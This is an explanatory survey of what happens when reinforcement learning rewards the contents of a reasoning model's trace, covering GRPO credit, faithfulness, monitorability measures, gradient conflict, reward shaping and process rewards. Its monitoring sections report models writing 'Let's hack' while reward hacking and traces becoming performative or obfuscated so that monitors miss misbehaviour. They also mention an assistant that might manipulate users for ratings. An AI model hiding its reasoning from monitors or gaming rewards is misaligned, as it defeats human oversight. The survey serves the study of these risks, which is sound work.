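# Rewarding the contents of a reasoning trace: effects on a model's decisions and on monitoring

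## How reasoning models are trained, and where a reward can be placed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it produces an answer, code or an action. This working is the *reasoning trace*, or trace, which many papers call the chain of thought (CoT). Everything after the trace is the *output*. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

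The trainer must decide whether the grader scores only a model's final output or also its reasoning trace. Suppose a model writes a reasoning trace and then a function that sorts customer records, and the function passes all its tests. The trainer can reward only the passing tests, or can also have the grader read the trace and deduct points if the reasoning rambled, contained a false step or mentioned a way to fool the tests. Reading the trace seems to give the grader more information with little extra effort, but it also makes the wording of the trace affect the score, and developers read traces to find out whether a model is cheating. Scoring the trace can therefore affect the code, the trace itself and the people who rely on it, and may help some of these while harming others.

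### How a score changes a model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. The *policy gradient* is the rule that turns a score into a change in the parameters. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, the change is

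Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters, s for the text so far, a for the token the model chose, and π(a | s) for the probability of that choice. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the token more likely. Ψ is the score. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely in future and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

A raw score makes a poor Ψ. If nine attempts in ten pass the tests, one more pass is hardly news, while a failure is. Most current methods therefore use an *advantage*, the amount by which an attempt beat the model's usual result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the usual result from the model's other attempts at the same prompt:

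advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does not use this second network.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the sorting function. A and B pass the tests and score 1, while C and D fail and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +1, and C and D each have an advantage of −1. If the grader also adds a point for a tidy trace, and only B and C have one, the totals for A to D become 1, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The last column of the table shows what happens if a tidy trace earns two points.

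| Attempt | Tests | Trace | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, tests plus trace | Advantage, trace counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | untidy | +1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| B | pass | tidy | +1 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| C | fail | tidy | −1 | 0 | +0.45 |
| D | fail | untidy | −1 | −1.41 | −1.34 |

A's code works and C's does not, yet the simple sum scores them equally. Doubling the trace score ranks C above A, so training makes the failed attempt more likely and the successful one less likely. The trace score also weakens the effect of the tests when two traces are equally tidy. The gap between a pass and a fail in such a pair (B and C, or A and D) is 2 with tests only, 1.41 with the sum and 0.89 with the doubled trace score.

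GRPO in its basic form then gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether the token is in the trace or the output. In the last column, C's tidy reasoning and broken code both receive +0.45, while A's rambling reasoning and correct code both receive −0.45.

Part of this misplaced credit cancels out over many groups. The trace is complete before the first line of code, so the trace score is a constant with respect to the code tokens. The *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook shows that a quantity already fixed when the model picks a token adds nothing, on average, to that token's update, though it does add noise. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation slightly spoils the cancellation.) The effect on the trace tokens does not cancel. Training pushes the model towards tidy traces, and the model then writes its code based on those traces and with the same parameters.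 The tests also affect how the trace is trained, since different reasoning leads to different code. So a grader that never sees the trace still trains it, but only for what it contributes to the output.

Adding scores together before normalising them has another drawback. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt scores 0, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the other attempt met one goal or both. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding the results, which beat plain GRPO in its experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding. This would still leave attempts A and C tied, because each one's separate advantages sum to 0. Another of the paper's findings is more relevant to trace scores. When one goal is much easier than the other, the model often pursues the easy one whatever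 the weights, and it helps to give the easy reward only when the hard goal is met. If a tidy trace counts only when the tests pass, the four advantages become +0.30, +1.51, −0.90 and −0.90, so both working programs score above the two that fail.

### Output rewards, trace rewards and process rewards

An *output reward* is a score that the grader computes only from the output. A *trace reward*, positive or negative, is a score that it computes wholly or partly from the trace. The names refer to the grader's input. As the arithmetic shows, either kind of reward can adjust all the tokens in both the trace and the output.

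A *process reward* is a trace reward that grades each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses process rewards, in which each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, each token in those steps receives −0.5, −1.5 and −2 respectively. Credit now varies along the trace, but a good step can still be penalised for a bad one that follows.

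*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an openly released reasoning model and its precursor, R1-Zero. The team rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers in mathematics and for code that passed a set of test cases. A format reward of equal weight checked that the reasoning sat between the proper tags. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning, because the team suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They also chose not to grade these tasks with a trained neural network, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

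R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team added a reward for keeping the trace in one language when training R1. On general requests, the helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the harmlessness grader scored the trace and the summary together. The effect of including the trace in harmlessness grading cannot be determined from the finished model alone.

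### Three questions about a rewarded trace

The cases in the literature are easier to compare if we ask separately whether the output improves, whether the trace influences the output, and whether a *monitor* (a person or model that reads traces or actions to detect misbehaviour) can use the trace. A case can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a reward for tidy reasoning might leave the code as good as before but fill the trace with clean text that does not influence the code. A trace might also determine every line of the code but be written in a shorthand that no one else can follow.

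The simplest question to settle is whether the output improves, which researchers can check by running the tests on new tasks. It is harder to tell whether the trace influences the output. The usual term is *faithfulness*, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the steps in the trace correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. Since nobody can read that reasoning directly, researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into traces or paraphrased them. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the altered text, and on others the model mostly ignored it. A trace can pass such a test without being fully faithful, because it can influence the answer and still omit something else that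 did, such as a hint in the prompt.

A *performative trace* is one that earns its score or looks right but has little influence on the output. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied a closely related mismatch, in which the model has settled on an answer internally but its text continues as if it had not. They stopped the reasoning at successive points and tried to recover the final answer with a probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity), by forcing the model to answer at once, and by having another model read the partial trace. If the answer can be recovered with the probe long before the reader can infer it from the text, the intervening text is performative. Their index compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise along the trace, and it is 0 when they rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the index was 0.417 on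 MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

So difficulty alone can change the measure a great deal, and finding out whether a trace reward made traces performative requires comparing models on the same questions. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a simpler check that needs no probe, comparing the probability of the model's answer after part of the trace with its probability after the whole trace. In nearly all the models examined, the probability rose as the trace went on, a sign that the text contributed to the answer.

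*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that knows no French. A trace can also be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2×2=4" in a long multiplication. The trace is not fully faithful, but any monitor that can multiply can follow it. Guan, Wang and colleagues consider faithfulness too strict a standard for safety work, and one that may be impossible to measure.

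### Putting a number on monitorability

The OpenAI group's measure, g-mean squared, is in its basic form the true positive rate (the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags) times the true negative rate (the share of well-behaved runs that it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 misbehaving runs and doesn't flag 90 of 100 well-behaved ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0.

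More familiar measures depend on how common the misbehaviour is, which makes them awkward for comparing models that cheat at different rates. If a monitor is right 99% of the time on both cheating and honest runs, its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.99 when half the runs are cheating and about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. Its G-mean squared is 0.98 in both cases.

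The calculation requires knowing which runs have the property, and Guan and colleagues determine or estimate this in several ways. Some of their coding tasks are impossible, so a run that passes the tests must have cheated. Some mathematics problems can be solved only with one of a few known theorems, so a correct answer shows that the model used one of them. In other tests they add something to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is D, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. No single run in these tests can be labeled with certainty, since the model might have picked D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the D answers gets the full detection score of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or 0.85.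 The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the rate for runs without the hint and the rate for runs with the hint in which the model did not choose D.

Researchers outside OpenAI have adopted this version, for example in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows why false alarms have to be counted. In one of its settings, delivering a nudge to the model explicitly instead of implicitly raised the detection rate by 11 points but raised g-mean squared by only 0.01.

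On OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations, a monitor that saw only the trace did far better than one that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. To test whether the suite could detect a damaged trace, OpenAI added trace rewards to the training of models the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One run rewarded traces that made later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the traces shrank, and some ended up as filler words such as "Weasel". Another run penalised any mention of three particular topics, including reward hacking, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, which was small. OpenAI suspects that those topics seldom came up in the training tasks, so the penalty rarely applied. The second run is therefore weak evidence that narrow penalties are harmless. Because only one evaluation showed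 a drop, the run is also good evidence that a short list of tests could miss the harm.

### Why readable traces are useful, and fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect traces to inform a monitor. The first, necessity, is that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers as the network computes each token, and a late result can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token. Because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use this text much as people do. The second reason, propensity,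 is that models often spell out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

Training on output rewards alone also helps here. When an ordinary chat model thinks out loud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless as the rest of its text. A trace that no grader reads is mostly free of that pressure, so it may contain an intention that the output would conceal.

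Necessity is the more reliable of the two reasons, but it does not guarantee that the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in the text, and some harmful acts take little reasoning. The paper also acknowledges that it is unknown how much of the monitoring success so far depends on necessity and how much on habit, which training could remove.

Reasoning traces could become harder to monitor in several ways. With much more reinforcement learning on outcomes, they could drift away from readable English, because nothing in the reward requires them to stay legible. Developers may also grade traces directly for brevity, style, valid steps or inoffensive content. Penalizing suspicious thoughts, for example, can teach a model to keep them out of the trace and misbehave anyway, which is called *obfuscation*. Rewards on the output can also affect the trace, since the same parameters produce both.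 New architectures might do long reasoning internally, without words. By the end of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless do not rule out grading traces. They write that process rewards might make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on traces, which does not rule out weaker pressure. Neither group says how much pressure is too much, and Korbak and colleagues list this as an open question.

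## What multi-task learning says about adding a second objective

A model scored separately on its answer and its trace has two objectives but one set of parameters. Researchers in *multi-task learning*, the practice of training one network on several objectives at once, studied this problem years before reasoning models existed. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers and game-playing agents, so the mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to carry over to traces. An *auxiliary objective* is a second objective that a trainer adds because it is expected to help the main one. A gain on one objective from training on another is called *positive transfer*, and a loss is called *interference*.

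### Why a second objective can help

An agent in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds a reward, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) gave an agent called UNREAL extra tasks that supply constant feedback. In one task, it learned how to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. In another, it predicted from three recent frames whether a reward was about to arrive. The team drew half of the examples for this task from rewarding moments, which are rare in normal play. A third task gave the agent extra practice at estimating future reward from stored experience. All the tasks shared image-processing layers with the part of the network that chose the agent's moves, so features learned for one could serve the others.

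On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, UNREAL raised the mean score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. On average, it needed only about a tenth as many steps to match the best performance of the same agent without the extra tasks. Training the agent to reconstruct the image it was seeing also gave it denser feedback, but that agent learned faster at first and finished with lower scores than one with no extra task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction made the network use its limited capacity on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

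UNREAL also had a safeguard that a trace reward lacks. The agent learned separate policies for changing pixels, and those policies never played the game. In simplified notation, with λ for the weight on the extra rewards, the two arrangements are

UNREAL: maximise E[R_game under π] + λ · E[R_pixels under π′]

trace reward: maximise E[R_output + λ · R_trace under π]

In the first line, the pixel reward can make π′ very strange, but it changes the game-playing policy π only through the features the two share. In the second, the model goes on to answer from the same text that earns the trace score, so a trace reward also acts directly on the model's behaviour. A trace reward can still bring better features and more frequent feedback, and the case for grading each step of a solution rests largely on the more frequent feedback.

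### When two gradients conflict

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses a model with a single parameter, θ, to show how a helpful objective can become harmful. The main loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, is (θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at 0. If training starts at θ = −20, both losses initially fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At θ = 5, their gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Minimising the sum of the two losses therefore moves the optimum from 10 to 5, where the main loss is still 25 however long training continues.

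Du and colleagues detect the conflict with the *cosine similarity* of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. They apply the auxiliary gradient only when this similarity is zero or positive. They prove that training still converges on the main objective if the steps are small enough, but they don't prove that it converges faster.

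In one experiment, an agent learned to move around small grids with advice from a teacher. The teacher had been trained on grids that also contained 10-point prizes, which the researchers then removed, so its advice was partly out of date. After 10,000 steps, an agent trained without the teacher's advice scored slightly above 1 point, one that only imitated the teacher scored 0, and one that added the two gradients scored 1. Agents that used the cosine to determine when to follow the teacher scored about 3. But when the teacher was perfect for the new task, these agents did worse than simple addition, because noise in the gradients led the cosine rule to reject good advice. The effects were also much smaller on handwritten digits. Adding copies rotated by 135 degrees as an auxiliary task raised the error from 2.11% to 2.50%, and the cosine rule reduced it only to 2.37%.

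The same arithmetic applies to a trace reward. Suppose a model has two parameters. The output reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the trace reward in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add), which is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. For a very small step, the change in a reward is proportional to the dot product of the update and that reward's gradient.

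| Update | Direction | Progress on output | Progress on trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gradient only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Conflict removed from trace gradient | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Conflict removed from both gradients | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The plain sum cuts progress on the output from 1 to 0.4. The third row avoids this by subtracting the part of the trace gradient that opposes the output gradient:

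g_trace − (g_trace · g_output ÷ ‖g_output‖²) g_output = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Adding what remains of the trace gradient to the output gradient gives (1, 0.8). Progress on the output returns to 1, but progress on the trace reward falls from 0.4 to 0.04. The cosine rule of Du and colleagues would drop the trace gradient and use the update in the first row.

The fourth row is the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which treats the two objectives equally and removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other. In this example the result is 1.6 times the plain sum, which is a longer step in the same direction. This always happens when two conflicting gradients have the same length, so with two objectives the method changes the direction of training only when one gradient is larger. That fits the paper's argument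 that opposed gradients are mostly harmless unless one is also much larger and the objective is sharply curved, so that the slope changes quickly along the step. The larger gradient then dominates the update, which improves its own objective less than expected and harms the other more than expected.

On simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network trained with gradient surgery learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another, while ordinary joint training failed on at least half of the tasks in each set. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the first set and 15 million more for the second. So the tasks had useful structure in common, but interference between them kept ordinary joint training from benefiting from it.

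### What a safe step does not guarantee

The update in the third row of the table protects the output only if the step is so small that the slopes stay the same. Suppose the output score is x − 2y², where x and y are the two parameters. At the starting point (0, 0) its gradient is (1, 0), as in the example. A tenth of the update (1, 0.8) raises the score by 0.087, slightly less than the 0.1 from a tenth of the output gradient alone, but the full update lowers the score by 0.28.

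After each training step, the model writes somewhat different traces and both gradients change. The trainer also has to estimate the gradients from a limited sample of attempts. Yu and colleagues' proof covers only two well-behaved (convex) objectives and small enough steps, and even then their method may not reach the best total score and may instead stop where the gradients are exactly opposed and cancel out. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the method has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to say in general where it will end up. Du and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a conflicting gradient can also be a mistake, because a step that hurts the main objective now could build features that help it later, although they did not see this happen.

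None of this protects someone reading the trace from being misled. The component that remains in the example, (0, 0.8), raises the trace score and has no first-order effect on the output score. Either clearer writing or a performative trace could produce that result.

### Language models trained on several rewards

Researchers have begun applying these methods to language models. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) attributes much of the *alignment tax*, the performance a model loses when developers train it to satisfy several preferences, to the common practice of summing gradients. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the one-sided rule in *ORPG*, training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on two pairs of rewards. They treated the first pair, helpfulness and safety, as equals. In mathematics, they gave correctness priority over a reward for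 keeping the response under about 4,000 tokens, and when the gradients conflicted they projected only the length gradient, as in the third row of the table. The trained model averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, and its responses were more accurate and shorter than the original model's.

Projection may not be the only cause of this result, because the method also rebalances gradients that already agree when one is much larger than the other. When Fang and colleagues tested the components separately in the helpfulness and safety experiments, rebalancing accounted for more of the improvement than removing conflicts did. The mathematics experiments also had less conflict to remove, because the length reward only compared correct responses with one another.

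Gradients can also conflict when there is only one reward. *GUPO* (2026) compares the gradients from different prompts in the same batch during GRPO training and finds pairs with negative cosines. A trainer who found a negative cosine between an output gradient and a trace gradient would therefore need to check whether it was more negative than those between prompts. Correcting for conflict can also introduce a bias. According to *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), when the user has given the objectives different weights, a conflict-averse correction can shift the update too far towards the one the user cares less about. The paper adds a clipping step to prevent this.

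### A reward that cannot change the goal

Gradient methods correct the update after two rewards conflict. A trainer could instead choose a second reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Early work on *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, showed the need for this. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent therefore collected reward on every lap by riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

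Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids such failures. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state, for example an estimate of how close the bicycle is to the target. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and the reverse. To see why, take γ = 1 and add up the extra rewards over one attempt:

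[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential of every final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, go through a more general proof line by line. It starts from the Bellman equation for Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, whose values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action does not change.

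Klassen's slides also include a toy version of the bicycle problem in which every move has a reward of −1. If each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, going forward and back gives a total of +1, so the learner gains by repeating the trip forever. With a potential, the move back also loses 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of each action's value, so the potential gives the learner a head start without changing its goal.

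An ordinary trace score does not have this form. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The grader could treat its score as the potential of the state at the end of the trace, but the potential would have to return to zero by the end of the output, so the reward for the rest of the output would have to subtract the score. Ordinary trace rewards do not include this subtraction.

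Suppose that messy, exploratory traces lead to working code 90% of the time and tidy ones 70% of the time, that working code earns 1 point, and that a tidy trace earns 0.5.

| Reward | Average for messy traces | Average for tidy traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Tests plus trace score | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Trace score only if tests pass | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Trace score, repaid after the output | 0.90 | 0.70 |

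The third row uses the remedy that Liu and colleagues recommend when one reward is easier than another. It narrows the gap, but training still favours the tidy traces that produce worse code. If the model could learn to write tidy traces whose code worked 90% of the time, the trade-off would disappear, and every row would rank tidy traces at least as high as messy ones. A trace reward outside the potential form therefore risks a loss but does not guarantee one. However, Ng and colleagues show that only added rewards of the potential form are safe without further assumptions about the task.

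In the protected version, the trace score would have no effect under basic GRPO. Basic GRPO works from each attempt's total reward, so the reward added for the trace and the amount later subtracted would cancel. A potential can only help if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

Some recent work on language models uses the theorem without fully meeting its conditions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential. The shaping rewards then add up to the score of the finished response. This score is the final potential, which the theorem requires to be zero, so the usual cancellation argument does not guarantee that the original goal is preserved. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, bases its potential on whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped at a given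 point. It applies the resulting rewards through GRPO and describes the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the whole system.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists reached a related conclusion about employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but they miss curiosity and creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect what the tests missed. The authors' model has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance, and the best bonus is

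α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which effort on each task raises the cost of extra effort on that same task. The denominator reduces the bonus when measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

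If the worker does not mind risk, the denominator is 1. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best bonus is 1 when work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier. When C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, so that the tasks compete, the best bonus is 0, and the employer should pay a flat wage even though the measured task has value. When the ratio is −0.5, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the best bonus rises to 2. In the extreme case, where the worker can move effort freely between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, any positive bonus leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured task, so a flat wage is best even for a worker who does not mind risk.

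A grader can easily check whether a trace is short, tidy or free of alarming phrases, but cannot easily check whether it is faithful. The multi-task model predicts that rewarding the easily checked qualities will reduce faithfulness if the two compete and increase it if they support each other. An AI model does not get tired or bored, so the "cost" must stand for something else, such as the limited space in a trace or the capacity of the network. A reward's description is not enough to determine the sign of C₁₂, which represents whether the two compete or support each other. The sign may differ between a reward for valid steps and a penalty for suspicious thoughts.

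The recommendation of a flat wage also depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some useful work without a bonus, including work that nobody measures. The equivalent for a reasoning model is the tendency, described by Korbak and colleagues, to spell out its reasoning even when it does not need to. If training on outputs alone erodes that tendency, leaving the trace unrewarded will not preserve it.

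### Two routes from a trace reward to the output

A trace reward can change the output through the text of the trace or through the model's parameters. With x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the output, the probability of an output is

P(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

A trace reward can change the first factor by making some traces more common. The output then changes because the model writes it after a different trace, even if it would respond to any given trace exactly as before. The reward can also change the second factor, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the output. For example, an update meant to make reasoning tidier may change the code the model writes after an identical trace. Applying the trace score only to the trace tokens does not prevent this, since those updates still change the shared parameters.

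Suppose the model in the earlier example initially writes messy and tidy traces equally often, so 80% of its programs work. A trace reward raises the share of tidy traces to 90%. If nothing else changes, the success rate falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. If the shared parameters also change so that 75% of the programs written after tidy traces work, the overall rate is 76.5%. The test results would show only the net loss of 3.5 points, although the shift to tidy traces lowered the rate by 8 points and the parameter change raised it by 4.5.

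Researchers could separate the routes by swapping traces between models. If the original model continues the trained model's traces, any change in the success rate comes from the text. In the example, the rate would be 72%. If the trained model continues the original model's traces, the rate would be 82.5%, and any change comes from the parameters because the text is the same.

The strength of the text route also matters for monitoring. When the output depends heavily on the trace, a trace reward that damages the reasoning tends to lower the success rate, and the output reward counteracts this. When the model mostly ignores its trace, the trace reward can change the text with little effect on the success rate, so the tests would not reveal that the trace had become performative.

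## Grading the steps of a mathematical solution

A wrong step in a mathematical solution usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding valid steps and rewarding right answers have much the same effect on training. A trace reward therefore has the best chance of improving the output in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) expected the two kinds of reward to diverge more outside mathematics. For example, an assistant graded on user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating its users. But developers have struggled to train on step scores even in mathematics. DeepSeek listed process reward models, the graders that produce these scores, among the unsuccessful attempts in its work on R1.

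### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems for which human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader selected one.

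| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
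| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the final-answer grader | Same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step grader | Same grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, but more of its right answers came with wrong steps. In one solution, the model correctly multiplied 6 face masks by 2 but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The reward did not depend on whether that explanation made sense. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

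A grader trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the grader could recognise a valid step more easily than it could work out the answer itself. They warn that this agreement with human judgments may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer by luck. Training a model against this grader rewards the contents of the trace, because the grader's score depends on them, even though all its labels came from outputs.

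Much of the improvement in the table comes from choosing among 96 solutions. When the imitation-trained model wrote one solution, always taking the most probable token, its final-answer error was 41.1%. Further training reduced this to 35.0% using final answers, 34.4% using the step grader, and 31.2% using the final-answer grader. Human step labels therefore added little to final answers as a training signal in this experiment. However, the step grader was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, far fewer than the final-answer grader, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label type.

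### How a process reward model is built

A *process reward model* is usually a language model with further training as a grader. The developer collects solutions, divides them into steps (often at line breaks) and obtains a label for each step. The grader reads the problem and the solution so far, and predicts the label at the end of each step. As the *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook explains, training ignores its predictions at all other tokens. For a solution with n steps, the loss is

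L = −Σₖ log p(labelₖ | problem, steps 1 to k)

where k runs from 1 to n. The loss is small when the grader assigns high probability to the correct labels.

The meaning of the score depends on how the steps were labelled. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labelled every earlier step correct and every step from the mistake onwards incorrect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of such graders by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that other developers label a step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a developer can have a model finish the solution several times from the same step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's value is 0.75. This method needs no human annotators, but it takes a great deal of computation. It also doesn't measure whether the step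 is valid, because a false step can have a high value if the model usually notices and corrects it.

### Selecting solutions is not training on them

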